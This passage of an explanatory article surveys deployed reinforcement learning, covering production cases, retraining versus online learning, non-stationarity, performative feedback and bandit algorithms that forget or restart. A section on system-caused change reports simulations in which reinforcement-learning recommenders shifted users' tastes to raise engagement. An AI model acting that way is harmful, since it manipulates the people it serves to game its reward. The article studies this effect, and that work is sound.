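# Safety, reliability, trust and changing conditions in deployed reinforcement learning systems

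## What a deployed reinforcement learning system is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to choose actions by trying them and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what follows. It differs from supervised learning, where the software learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The method first became famous through games such as backgammon, Go and Dota 2. Companies now use it to recommend videos, bid for advertising space, restock warehouses and train chatbots. A system counts as deployed once its choices have consequences outside a simulator or a test bench. Its operators then have to decide what to do when conditions change from those in training, which mistakes are unacceptable whatever the gain, and how far to rely on the system. Game-playing programs seldom raise these questions.

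### The decision problem

A controller for a large building's cooling plant might read the water temperatures, the weather and the building's load every five minutes, then pick set-points. These are target values, such as the temperature of the chilled water, that simpler control loops track. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a live trial of a similar system in two commercial buildings, with a five-minute step, about fifty readings and a twelve-part action.

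Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process. The state describes the plant at the moment of choice, and the action is the set of set-points. The dynamics describe how the next state depends on the current state and the action, usually in terms of probabilities. For example, colder water now means cooler rooms in twenty minutes, unless a crowd walks in. The reward function gives each step a number, here minus the energy the plant used. The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training searches for a good policy, but people have to supply most of the rest, including which readings go into the state, which set-points the controller may change and what the reward measures.

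A good policy is one with a high expected discounted return. The return adds up the rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The objective is an expected return because the dynamics are partly random. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains γ as the chance that the process continues for another step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. For the cooling controller, that is about a hundred steps, or a little over eight hours, when γ is 0.99, and ten steps, or fifty minutes, when γ is 0.9.

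The choice of discount factor, γ, changes the system's behaviour. Suppose that chilling the water early uses 10 extra units of energy now and saves 4 units in each of the next three steps. The discounted savings are 11.8 units when γ is 0.99, which makes early chilling worthwhile, but only 3.5 units when γ is 0.5, which is less than the extra energy used. The engineers in Rawat's cooling trial dropped the discount and summed energy over a fixed horizon, because facility managers found that easier to reason about.

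Two common quantities are the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, and the action-value, which is the expected return if the system takes a particular action first and then follows the policy. If the set-points had no effect beyond the next five minutes, the task would be a contextual bandit, a series of separate one-step choices, and would need neither these quantities nor long-run planning.

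"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Real plants break this rule because their sensors miss part of the state. Nobody measures the scale building up inside a heat exchanger, and few buildings have sensors that count the people in them. Gazi and colleagues point out that data from a partly hidden process look as if the dynamics were changing even when they are fixed. An engineer who sees performance drift therefore cannot tell from the drift alone whether the plant has changed or the sensors never measured enough of its state.

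Non-stationarity is a real change over time in the dynamics or in the rewards that actions bring, as when a contractor replaces a chiller. Distribution shift is broader and covers any difference between the situations in training and those in use. A heatwave hotter than anything in the training data is a distribution shift even if every pump behaves exactly as before.

### Frozen, retrained and online

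A policy can be trained in a simulator, on recorded data (offline learning) or through its own live interactions (online learning). What happens to it after launch matters at least as much as how it was trained.

The simplest option is to freeze the policy after training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this "train-then-fix" in *Position*, which argues that deployed systems should keep learning. They list its successes, including AlphaGo, a Gran Turismo racing agent and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. Freezing worked in these cases, they argue, because the environment did not change, or a simulator copied it well, or the run was short. Engineers at a cooling plant can test a frozen policy for as long as they like, and in August it will respond to the same readings just as it did in April. But by August a pump may have worn, and the policy will still choose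 set-points suited to the plant as it was in April. A frozen policy cannot correct for this, so someone has to monitor the results.

Many operators retrain on a schedule instead. Facebook's notification system does so daily, according to Rawat, and Alibaba's stock-replenishment policy gets a new version about every six weeks, trained on the latest ninety days of data. Behdin and colleagues draw the resulting performance as a sawtooth that declines until the policy is retrained and then jumps back up. Anything that changes between two retrainings goes uncorrected until the next one. A ninety-day window can also miss whole seasons, since one that ends in September contains no winter data. Each new version is a different policy, so the old version's test results do not carry over to it. A learner working from records can also assign unrealistic values to actions that the records never contain,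 which is one reason the Facebook team relied on frequent retraining and on checks before deployment.

Online learning lets a deployed system respond quickly to change by continuing to learn during use. The ride-hailing company DiDi updates its table of location values every ten seconds. In 2021, its American counterpart Lyft began using online learning to match drivers to riders, and Behdin and colleagues credit it with over $30 million a year in extra revenue. However, within days, the policy in use is no longer the one the engineers approved. Bad data also affect the system's behaviour directly; a failing sensor can corrupt the learning signal. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global launch, the team ran switchback experiments, which alternate the old and new policies in live use and compare the outcomes.

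There is no sharp line between a system that keeps learning after deployment and one that is retrained periodically. Behdin and colleagues count the code-completion tool Cursor Tab as a continual learner (one that keeps learning through a series of changes), though its makers release a newly trained model every hour and a half to two hours. They accept periodic retraining as a kind of continual learning, but object that a person outside the system decides when it happens. For oversight, the time between updates probably matters less than whether anyone examines the new policy before it acts.

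Gazi and colleagues would keep that examination. They study systems that deal with people, such as a phone app that decides when to send a health prompt. They describe practice as a cycle in which the algorithm learns online during a deployment, people analyse the records afterwards, and a revised version goes back into use (redeployment). Such systems can do little exploration, which means deliberately trying uncertain actions, because an annoyed user may delete the app.

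Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before launch. They reply that conditions change, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. This is a fair reason not to treat a frozen policy as safe by default, but it does not show that a self-updating policy is safer. In both of their commercial cases, one bad choice leads to a slow pickup or a useless line of code, whereas the consequences could be more serious in a chilled-water plant that serves a clinic. They also limit their argument to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward after launch, and they exempt solved problems such as checkers, where there is nothing left to learn.

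### What is actually in use

Papers that call their results "real-world" outnumber systems in real use. Rawat finds that many of these papers report only simulations or backtests. Rawat counts a case as production only if documents show what the learner controlled, how it reached live use, which guardrails and fallbacks (procedures fixed in advance that take over on failure) surrounded it, and how the company measured the effect. A well-known study of share trading used a year and a half of millisecond data from Nasdaq, but it does not meet this standard because its policy never placed a live order.

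These are the main cases that remain, with one pilot that led a hotel chain to adopt its system.

| Use | What the learned part sets | What the rest of the system does | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | One of several shortlists of videos | A separate model ranks the pooled list and builds the page | 0.85% more watch time from one refinement |
| Facebook notifications | Whether to send or drop each one | A controller tunes the threshold to hold volume steady | Higher activity, no figure |
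| Meta advertising bids | A couple of dozen parameters in an existing bidding rule | The rule places every bid | About 0.17% on the platform's metric |
| DiDi dispatch | The long-run value of having a driver in a given place | A standard matching algorithm pairs drivers and riders | 1.3% more driver income |
| YouTube video encoding | The compression level of each frame | The encoder does everything else | 4% fewer bits on live traffic |
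| Alibaba stock replenishment | A target stock level for each product and warehouse | A fixed formula subtracts stock on hand and on order | Stock turns over one to two days faster |
| Budget hotels in Shanghai | The average discount for a night | A linear program splits rooms among rate classes | 11.8% more revenue per available room |

The middle columns show Rawat's main finding, which is that the learner usually controls one narrow component of a system the firm already ran. For example, DiDi's dispatcher lists the possible pairings of drivers and riders every two seconds and scores each one. The score rises with the fare, falls with the pickup distance, and includes the difference in value between the destination and the driver's current location. A matching algorithm that predates the learner then picks the set of pairings with the highest total score. Reinforcement learning supplies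 only the location values, which can make a ride to a busy district score higher than a slightly more expensive ride to an empty suburb.

Firms limit what the learned policy controls because errors are expensive. An under-trained bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours, so Meta trains its bidder entirely on recorded data, copies the tuned parameters into the old bidding rule and discards the neural networks. Alibaba's replenishment system is the clearest exception. It manages stock for more than a million product-warehouse pairs, although even there a textbook inventory formula converts the learned target into an order.

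Rawat puts the typical gain at one or two per cent over a good existing system. That figure fits the giant platforms better than the survey as a whole. The hotel pilot covered five hotels. The cooling trial, which Rawat classes as a field experiment rather than settled production, cut energy use by 9 per cent in one building and 13 per cent in another.

The inventory also has gaps. It omits Lyft and Cursor Tab, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre. Rawat deliberately excludes robotics, finds no production case in health care, and finds reinforcement learning in finance only in backtests. Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials of health apps that learn, so medicine seems to be at the trial stage. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from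 a few very large technology companies, which have enough traffic to make an improvement of a fraction of a per cent worthwhile. Firms of any size have little reason to publish failed attempts.

### Language models

The most widely used products of reinforcement learning are now language models, and they fit the pattern badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning". *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the policy, the prompt plus everything written so far as the state, and the next token (a word or fragment of a word) as the action. During training, the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards higher scores. The adjusted model then generates the next batch. The scores come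 from people's preferences, from other AI models or from checks a computer can run. These checks have become central for mathematics and code, as *MInTRL* (2026) notes, and developers now extend them to models that use tools over many steps.

Most of this learning ends before the model is released. Rawat therefore classifies InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, as a training-time use of reinforcement learning, which shaped the policy before customers used the model. Such a model is frozen at launch, and its successor follows some months later. The operational work therefore shifts to training. Engineers who wrote earlier about running reinforcement learning, for instance in mobile radio networks, were concerned with keeping an agent working properly in its environment. Zhang and colleagues focus on managing the training run, and warn that a run can keep executing without producing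 dependable improvements.

A bidding learner at Meta can only make small adjustments to a couple of dozen numbers, whereas a language model can write anything, and one with tools can run commands on a computer. A language model therefore doesn't offer the reassurance that comes from placing a small learned part inside a trusted older controller.

### Taylor's argument

In 2023, when there were fewer deployments to study, Matthew E. Taylor argued in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that people are part of reinforcement learning from start to finish. Taylor objected to the usual picture of an agent left alone with its environment. "Human in the loop" here means that people shape, check or correct the system at one or more stages of its life, which the paper divides into five phases.

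In the first phase, problem identification, technical and business staff decide whether the cooling plant is a suitable case and whether the savings would justify the effort. In formulation, experts on the plant help machine-learning engineers choose the states, actions and reward. The learning phase involves decisions about data, simulators and algorithms. Taylor adds a parallel phase, 3′, in which people speed up the learning. For example, a plant engineer could demonstrate good control, or a layperson could say which of two runs looks better. Someone must then decide whether to deploy, which requires judging whether a policy with a high reward behaves as intended. Maintenance, the last phase, has no natural end. A new chiller may require training from scratch, data from a new sensor must be added to the state, and a change in business goals requires a change in the reward.

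Taylor's paper includes a grid showing which groups of people are useful at each phase. It marks machine-learning specialists at every phase and laypeople only at phase 3′. The decision to deploy involves every group except laypeople: business staff, subject experts, operations engineers and machine-learning specialists. Maintenance involves only two groups, which seems few for the longest phase. Taylor also worries about companies that have no machine-learning specialists in house.

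In discussing maintenance, Taylor says it is very likely that people will come across "novel problems" of safety, reliability, trust, continual learning and non-stationarity as more systems go live, and that all of these will need human-in-the-loop thinking "to develop best practices".

That sentence makes two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that new problems will appear. The broad categories of problem were hardly new in 2023, since Behdin and colleagues cite studies of the hazards of deployed learning from 2016 and 2019. The claim is therefore informative only if live systems revealed specific problems that researchers had missed or badly underrated. An older case in Rawat's survey illustrates this kind of problem. When Alibaba tested a bidding agent on ten advertisers who shared no keywords, purchases per unit of cost rose 35 per cent. With a thousand competing advertisers,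 the same design produced a rise of only 6 per cent, because each agent's bids had become part of every other agent's environment.

The other claim is that people must develop practices for dealing with such problems. Alibaba's engineers did so here by adding a shared reward for the advertisers' joint result, and the gain recovered to 13 per cent. Nobody approved the individual bids, and nobody could have, because the platform ran about a hundred million auctions a day. Even the cooling plant makes 288 decisions a day. An engineer who writes the rule "if no safe set-point remains, return control to the old controller" has done human-in-the-loop work in Taylor's sense, though they may well be away when the rule takes effect.

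Taylor leaves open how much real-time supervision a deployed system needs, and does not demand that a person supervise every action. Taylor thinks full autonomy is unlikely "in the near-future" for identifying problems, formulating them and deploying systems, but grants that better algorithms may gradually reduce the need for people. Behdin and colleagues want the agent to decide when and how to update, and other researchers have tried to automate parts of the design.

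### Safety, reliability and trust

Three words in Taylor's list overlap in ordinary speech, so they need separate definitions. A system is safe to the extent that it stays within its safety constraints, which are limits on actions or outcomes that apply whatever the reward. If the reward is only minus the energy used, a plant scores best by standing idle, which is dangerous, so engineers add constraints such as a maximum temperature for the clinic on the second floor.

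A system is reliable if it keeps performing as well as people expected in the conditions it meets. A policy so cautious that it hands control back every hot afternoon may be safe but unreliable. Another policy might save a tenth of the energy every month, and so look reliable in its monthly figures, but still be unsafe because it let the clinic overheat once in August.

Trust is the readiness of operators or users to rely on the system. It is calibrated when they rely on the system where it is right and override it where it is wrong. An engineer who switches the controller off after a week because the set-points look odd has withdrawn trust, perhaps wrongly. Managers at the Shanghai hotels would not act on a room allocation they could not explain, so the designers reduced the learner's output to a single average discount, a number the managers already used, and the managers accepted it. The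 designers tested separately whether the discounts were any good, by comparing the pilot hotels' revenue with that of a weighted mix of other hotels in the city.

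## How conditions change after a policy is trained

The designers of the Shanghai hotel pilot compared their hotels with others in the city because demand for rooms changes regardless of the pricing system. Operators of every deployed system have the same difficulty separating the policy's effects from other changes. When results get worse, the cause may be the policy, the equipment, the weather or the people in the building, and each needs a different remedy.

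### What can change

In the cooling plant's Markov decision process, the dynamics P and the reward function R stayed the same throughout. To describe a plant that changes, researchers give both a time index t:

next state ~ Pₜ(next state | state, action)

reward = Rₜ(state, action)

*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) essentially defines a process as stationary if its transition probabilities P and rewards R are the same at every time step t. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) let every part of the problem vary with time, including the available actions, the observations and the discount factor. Their survey covers models that adapt by reading a record of recent events instead of being retrained, but their three questions suit any deployed policy: what changes, how the change unfolds,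 and how much of it the system can observe.

Sometimes the only thing that changes is how often each situation occurs. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva, a system that selected arriving travellers for testing at all 40 entry points to Greece from August to November 2020. They estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have in the peak season, but only 1.36 times as many in October. They attribute most of the drop to a fall in tourist numbers, which meant that the tests covered 31 per cent of arrivals instead of 18 per cent. Careful selection matters less when a larger share of travellers is tested, so Eva's advantage could shrink even if it selected travellers just as well as before.

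A policy that already makes the best choice in every situation can remain optimal when the frequency of those situations changes, as long as its choices don't affect later situations. If they do, the best choice can depend on how often each situation occurs. For example, chilling water early is worthwhile only when a hot afternoon follows, so a run of hot afternoons can change the best set-point for the morning. The policy may also have always performed poorly in the situations that have become common. If it trained on only ten high-load days, it may handle them badly, but this matters little until they make up half the month.

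A change in the dynamics means that the same set-point, under the same conditions, has a different result, as when a worn pump moves less water. When the reward function changes, the physical result is the same but its score differs. This happens if the reward is minus the electricity bill and the supplier doubles the afternoon price. (People's wishes can also change while the reward function stays as it was, which is a separate problem.)

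Sensors and controls change too. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a working drinking-water plant where dirt and moisture made readings noisy until operators cleaned the sensors by hand. A fault like this changes a policy's inputs but not the water itself. Some policies can correct for such faults. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the original account of the two-building cooling trial, reports that the policy learned to correct for some sensor miscalibration.

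New or missing equipment is harder to adapt to, because the policy's inputs and outputs no longer match the plant. Gazi and colleagues say that online learning can help when the relationships between existing variables change. If the available actions or data sources change, people have to redesign and redeploy the system.

### A rise in cost with two possible causes

Suppose a policy controls the set-points of a cooling plant but has no influence on the load. It chooses the set-points that minimize energy use, and the plant uses 60 units of energy on a low-load day and 100 on a high-load day. The plant then goes through two changes.

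| Period | Low-load day | High-load day | Share of high-load days | Mean cost | Best attainable mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 60 | 100 | 10% | 64 | 64 |
| Summer | 60 | 100 | 50% | 80 | 80 |
| Summer, worn equipment | 60 | 130 | 50% | 95 | 87.5 |

In spring, 90% of days cost 60 and the other 10%, the high-load days, cost 100, so the mean daily cost is 64. In summer, half the days are high-load days and the mean rises to 80. Retraining would gain nothing because the policy is still optimal. After the equipment wears, high-load days cost 130 at the usual set-point but would cost 115 at a different one. The mean rises by 15 to 95. A better policy could lower it to 87.5, but the remaining increase of 7.5 will last until someone repairs the equipment.

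An engineer cannot tell from the average alone which change occurred. A mean of 80 would also fit a plant where only 10 per cent of days are high-load but a serious fault has raised their cost to 260. If somebody recorded the load, the engineer can distinguish these cases by averaging the two kinds of day separately. In the healthy summer the two averages are still 60 and 100, and after the wear they are 60 and 130. These averages do not show that another set-point would cost 115, because the policy never tries it. Someone has to test that set-point, simulate it, or know the machinery well enough to suspect the lower cost.

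Run and Ding recommend judging adaptation by dynamic regret, the gap between what a system achieved and what the best policy for current conditions would have achieved. In the example, dynamic regret is zero until the equipment wears and 7.5 units a day afterwards, so it identifies the change that calls for a new policy. Gazi and colleagues note that nobody can observe true regret in a live system, because calculating it requires knowing how well the optimal policy would do. The figure of 87.5 is available here only because the example is invented.

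Energy savings in the two-building cooling trial grew as the evaluation went on. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* gives three possible reasons: the system had more data to learn from, engineers fixed software problems, and autumn weather left more room to optimise. Weather probably explains part of the increase, because savings were generally larger at lower temperatures and loads. The paper suggests that equipment running near its maximum leaves the controller fewer useful choices. Any savings due to mild weather would therefore shrink when the heat returned the following summer, while those from a better model should last.

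### Hidden variables that look like change

A hidden variable can make fixed dynamics seem to change. Suppose the controller reads temperatures but not the number of people in the building. For a given temperature reading and set-point, the rooms become too warm 20 per cent of the time on quiet days and 60 per cent of the time during a conference, and these probabilities never change.

In a month with conferences on a tenth of the days, the records show rooms overheating 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 per cent of the time. In a month with conferences on half the days, they show 40 per cent. With h for the hidden variable, the calculation is:

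apparent Pₜ(next reading | reading, action) = Σₕ P(next reading | reading, action, h) × Prₜ(h | reading)

The first factor on the right is fixed, and only the weights on quiet and busy days vary with t. The apparent change would disappear if a device counted people.

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, treat hidden state and non-stationarity as alternative views of one challenge, though engineers would respond to them differently. They might deal with hidden state by adding a sensor or giving the policy a memory of recent readings, but if the plant itself has changed, they need fresh data about it.

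Adding sensors to the drinking-water plant would not capture everything that affects it. The plant already reports 480 values every second, yet Janjua and colleagues list influences that would be impractical to measure, including riverbed erosion, new farming practices upstream and a fire in the town that suddenly draws on the supply. A learner could model exactly how a chemical dose reduces the cloudiness of the water and still predict badly after a storm. Janjua and colleagues conclude that capturing the plant's true state is probably impossible, so learning has to continue during use.

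The same plant also undergoes a large change that is easy to handle. Several times a day it pumps water backwards through its filters to clean them, which alters the readings so much that even the range of valid values is different. The team included the plant's current operating mode in the state given to the learner, so the switch became part of the ordinary dynamics.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

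*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents sudden change as a series of regimes, with dynamics P₀ and reward function R₀ until time T₀, then P₁ and R₁ until T₁, and so on. Eva had to handle such changes because infection rates among travellers from a given country could jump without warning. Bastani and colleagues found that public case counts most often lagged the rate among arriving travellers by nine days, which made the counts a poor way to detect these jumps. Eva's designers discarded test results more than 16 days old, since old results mislead when rates change abruptly, and reserved some tests for groups they knew little about.

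*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models gradual change with an unobserved parameter, ωₜ (omega), that drifts over time and alters the dynamics. In a chiller, ω might be the thickness of the scale inside a pipe. Good records of slow wear under a live learned controller are scarce, perhaps because no single day shows a clear change. The water plant comes closest, although the learners there only made predictions from replayed records and controlled nothing. The plant's sensors gradually became dirty, then recovered abruptly after a cleaning.

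The parameter ωₜ can also return to earlier values, as it does with the seasons. Janjua and colleagues describe a river that supplies the plant with clean, cold water from under the ice in winter. The spring thaw brings a surge of cloudy water with more organic matter, rain and mountain snow bring further surges in early summer, and by late summer the river is much as it was in winter. The cooling trial, which had larger savings in cooler weather, is the clearer case among systems under live control. In December, therefore, last winter's records may be more useful than July's. Run and Ding stress that age alone does not make evidence invalid.

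Theorists often summarize these changes in one number. The variation budget in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the largest change in any reward from one episode to the next and adds these changes up over the whole run, with a second sum for the transition probabilities. If the cost of a high-load day rises from 100 to 130, it adds 30 to the budget, whether the rise happens overnight or at 0.3 a day for a hundred days. A seasonal swing up to 130 and back adds 60 every year, although the cost ends where it began. An operator deciding how long to keep old data needs to know whether change is sudden, gradual or seasonal, as well as the total that the budget measures.

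### Change that the system causes

Some conditions change regardless of what the policy does. For example, a cooling controller has no effect on whether a heatwave arrives. Most theory of non-stationarity deals with this kind of change. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that this theory typically assumes the amount of change is bounded and does not depend on the policy. The assumption that change is independent of the policy fails when people respond to the system.

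*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Snow on the roads is an ordinary distribution shift for a crash predictor trained in summer. If the predictor's warnings make drivers brake, the resulting fall in crashes is a welcome auto-induced shift. A news recommender can cause such shifts by driving away some kinds of reader or by changing the interests of those who stay.

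*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) builds this feedback into the decision process by making the dynamics and rewards, P_π and R_π, functions of the deployed policy π. One of its examples is a self-driving car, since pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently around it. Alibaba's competing bidding agents are another case of this feedback.

In this framework, a performatively optimal policy earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it has produced, so retraining there would not improve on it. Mandal and colleagues show that the two can differ even in a task with one state and two actions. Their example can model habituation if one action is to send a phone user a prompt and the other is to send nothing.

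Let θ (theta) be the share of occasions on which the app stays silent. Silence gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and a prompt gives 0.5 + εθ, so prompts work better on a user who receives fewer of them. If the app always sends a prompt, θ is 0 and both actions give 0.5. Retraining finds nothing better, so the policy is stable. But if ε is 0.2 and the app stays silent a quarter of the time, silence gives 0.45, prompts give 0.55 and the average is 0.525, which is the best possible.

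But an engineer who retrains on data from that better policy will find that sending a prompt earns more reward than not sending one, and the new policy will send prompts every time. The user then gets used to them and the reward falls back to 0.5, so retraining on fresh data, the usual remedy for changing conditions, has made things worse. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a method that aims for the optimal policy. According to the paper, all earlier methods in this line of work aimed only for the stable policy.

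Repeated retraining may never settle on a stable policy. Mandal and colleagues prove that it does if the environment responds smoothly and the training objective includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty their proof requires grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount factor. This is 10,000 when γ is 0.9 and 100 million when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee has little practical value for a controller that plans far ahead. In their simulation, one agent steered across a grid and another could override its moves. The first agent's policy failed to converge when the second agent's response was very sharp.

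People usually respond to a new policy gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the environment depend on its own previous dynamics as well as on the deployed policy. For example, if an app's users tire of prompts over several weeks, a two-day trial would mostly measure habits formed under the old policy.

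A user's fatigue is a hidden variable. If the app could measure it, habituation would be part of the ordinary dynamics, and a learner that planned ahead could space out its prompts. However, a learner that can plan for changes in people can also increase its reward by causing them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, showed this with simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Users with some tastes chose less randomly, which made it easier to keep them engaged. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term. The team scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes, averaging over 1,000 simulated runs.

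| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender achieved 31 per cent more engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. It had shifted users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The short-term recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a learner would benefit from shifting tastes, and they caution that real users may behave differently. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary engagement figures can hide this effect, but does not estimate its size on a real platform.

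Training only for immediate results does not remove the risk entirely. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender scored only on how accurately it predicted clicks. They trained 20 copies side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst few with copies of the best. This selection raised accuracy but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. A plausible reason is that selection favours copies that have already made their readers predictable. A company that keeps whichever version scores best in live tests may unintentionally favour versions that make users more predictable.

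Eva's use in Greece included deliberate feedback. When Eva estimated a high infection rate among travellers from a country, Greek officials could require its travellers to show a negative test before arrival. Bastani and colleagues estimate that this requirement cut non-essential travel from such countries by about 39 per cent, and it also lowered the infection rate among those who still came. The next round of test results therefore came from a different group of travellers, and the lower rate was an effect of Greece's rule rather than evidence that the outbreak abroad was fading.

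## Algorithms that adapt to change, and their limits

Eva's designers ignored test results more than 16 days old. Discarding old data is the simplest way for a learning system to adapt, and it works because an estimate built only from recent data will eventually reflect current conditions. Other methods gradually give old data less weight, restart learning at fixed times or when they detect a change, or try to predict the next change. All of these methods make assumptions about how conditions change, and they perform badly when those assumptions are wrong.

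### Forgetting old data

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1.0 per trial, and the learner has accurately estimated B's reward as 0.8. After 1,000 trials of A, its reward drops to 0.5. From then on, every trial of A earns 0.3 less than a trial of B would.

If the learner averages its whole history, its estimate for A after n more trials is

(1,000 × 1.0 + n × 0.5) / (1,000 + n)

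This stays above 0.8 until n passes 666.7, so the learner keeps choosing A for about 667 trials and loses about 200. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) call this effect of old evidence "belief inertia" in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*.

A sliding window keeps only the most recent trials. With a window of 100, each new trial at 0.5 replaces an old one at 1.0, so the estimate falls by 0.005 per trial. The learner switches after about 41 trials and loses about 12 units of reward.

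Discounting keeps every trial but multiplies its weight by a fixed factor below 1 each time a new one arrives. (This factor is separate from γ, which discounts future rewards.) With a factor of 0.99, a trial from 100 steps ago has 37 per cent of the weight of a new one, and the learner switches after about 51 trials.

Faster forgetting makes the estimates noisier. Suppose each payment varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. An average of 100 trials has a standard error of 0.1, so A's true lead of 0.2 over B before the drop is only twice that. The last column below shows how often noise alone would make A look worse than B at a given moment before the drop, assuming the averages follow a normal distribution. The other columns ignore the noise.

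| Data used to estimate A | Trials before switching | Reward lost | Chance of a mistaken preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All history | 667 | 200 | Under one in a billion |
| Last 300 trials | 121 | 36 | 0.03% |
| Discounted by 1% a trial | 51 | 15 | 0.2% |
| Last 100 trials | 41 | 12 | 2% |
| Last 10 trials | 5 | 1.5 | 26% |

### When a neglected action improves

The learner detected A's decline because it was choosing A. Suppose instead that A's reward stays at 1.0 while B's rises from 0.8 to 1.2. A learner that always chooses A will detect no change, however short its window, and will indefinitely receive 0.2 less per trial than it would from B. It has to explore to discover that B has improved.

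Suppose the learner tries B on every twentieth trial and averages its last ten results from B. Before B improves, it loses 10 units of reward per 1,000 trials by exploring. After B improves, it needs six tries to raise B's average above 1.0, which takes about 120 trials and loses about 23 units. If it tries B only on every hundredth trial, it loses 2 units per 1,000 trials before the improvement, but then takes about 600 trials to detect it and loses about 119 units.

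Exploring more often helps much less if the learner keeps all its old records. Suppose option B improves after 1,000 trials. A learner that tried B on every twentieth trial has 50 records of B yielding a reward of 0.8 and needs 51 good ones to outweigh them, which takes another 1,020 trials. A learner that tried B on every hundredth trial has only ten old records to outweigh and needs 1,100 trials, so exploring five times as often saves only 80 trials.

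Mendelson and Tadmor prove a general version of this for ε-greedy, a method that picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the best average reward. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until about halfway through the run and then gives 1. The expected loss over T trials is at least T/8, whatever the value of ε.

Many algorithms explore in a more directed way by adding a bonus to each action's average reward. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm records more results for that action. The algorithm chooses the action with the highest total, which is called the upper confidence bound (UCB). *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) combines UCB with discounting and with sliding windows. When an action's past results leave the window, its bonus grows and the algorithm tries that action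 again.

Mendelson and Tadmor show that no window length makes sliding-window UCB as good as the best methods on problems with at most one change. A long window makes the algorithm slow to react to a change, while a short one makes it keep retesting inferior actions even when nothing has changed. Over T trials, the worst-case loss of sliding-window UCB grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), while another algorithm's grows roughly as √T. For a million trials, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

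### Restarts and change detection

A scheduled restart erases all of the learner's estimates. In the first example, the delay between A's drop and the learner's switch is two-thirds of the number of trials between the last restart and the drop, unless the next restart comes first. A learner that restarted 100 trials before the drop switches after 67 trials, while one that restarted 500 trials before it needs 334.

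RestartQ-UCB applies this idea to Markov decision processes by resetting its table of action-values at the end of each epoch, a fixed block of episodes. The formula for the number of epochs requires an estimate of how much the environment will change. If that estimate is eight times larger, the formula gives four times as many epochs. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a "significant gap between theory and practice" for this algorithm. Most real problems have some structure worth remembering, which a full restart discards.

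Change-detection methods restart the learner only when the data indicate a change. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, build one such method, DAL, from three parts. An ordinary bandit algorithm makes most of the choices. A schedule forces it to try a small set of actions at intervals, chosen so that any change worth detecting will affect at least one of them. A detector monitors the results, and when it signals a change, DAL resets the algorithm and clears the detector's records.

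One of the detectors they use, the generalised likelihood ratio test, considers every way to split an action's record into an earlier and a later part. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, a split with k trials before it and m after it has the score

score = [k × m / (k + m)] × (difference between the two averages)² / (2σ²)

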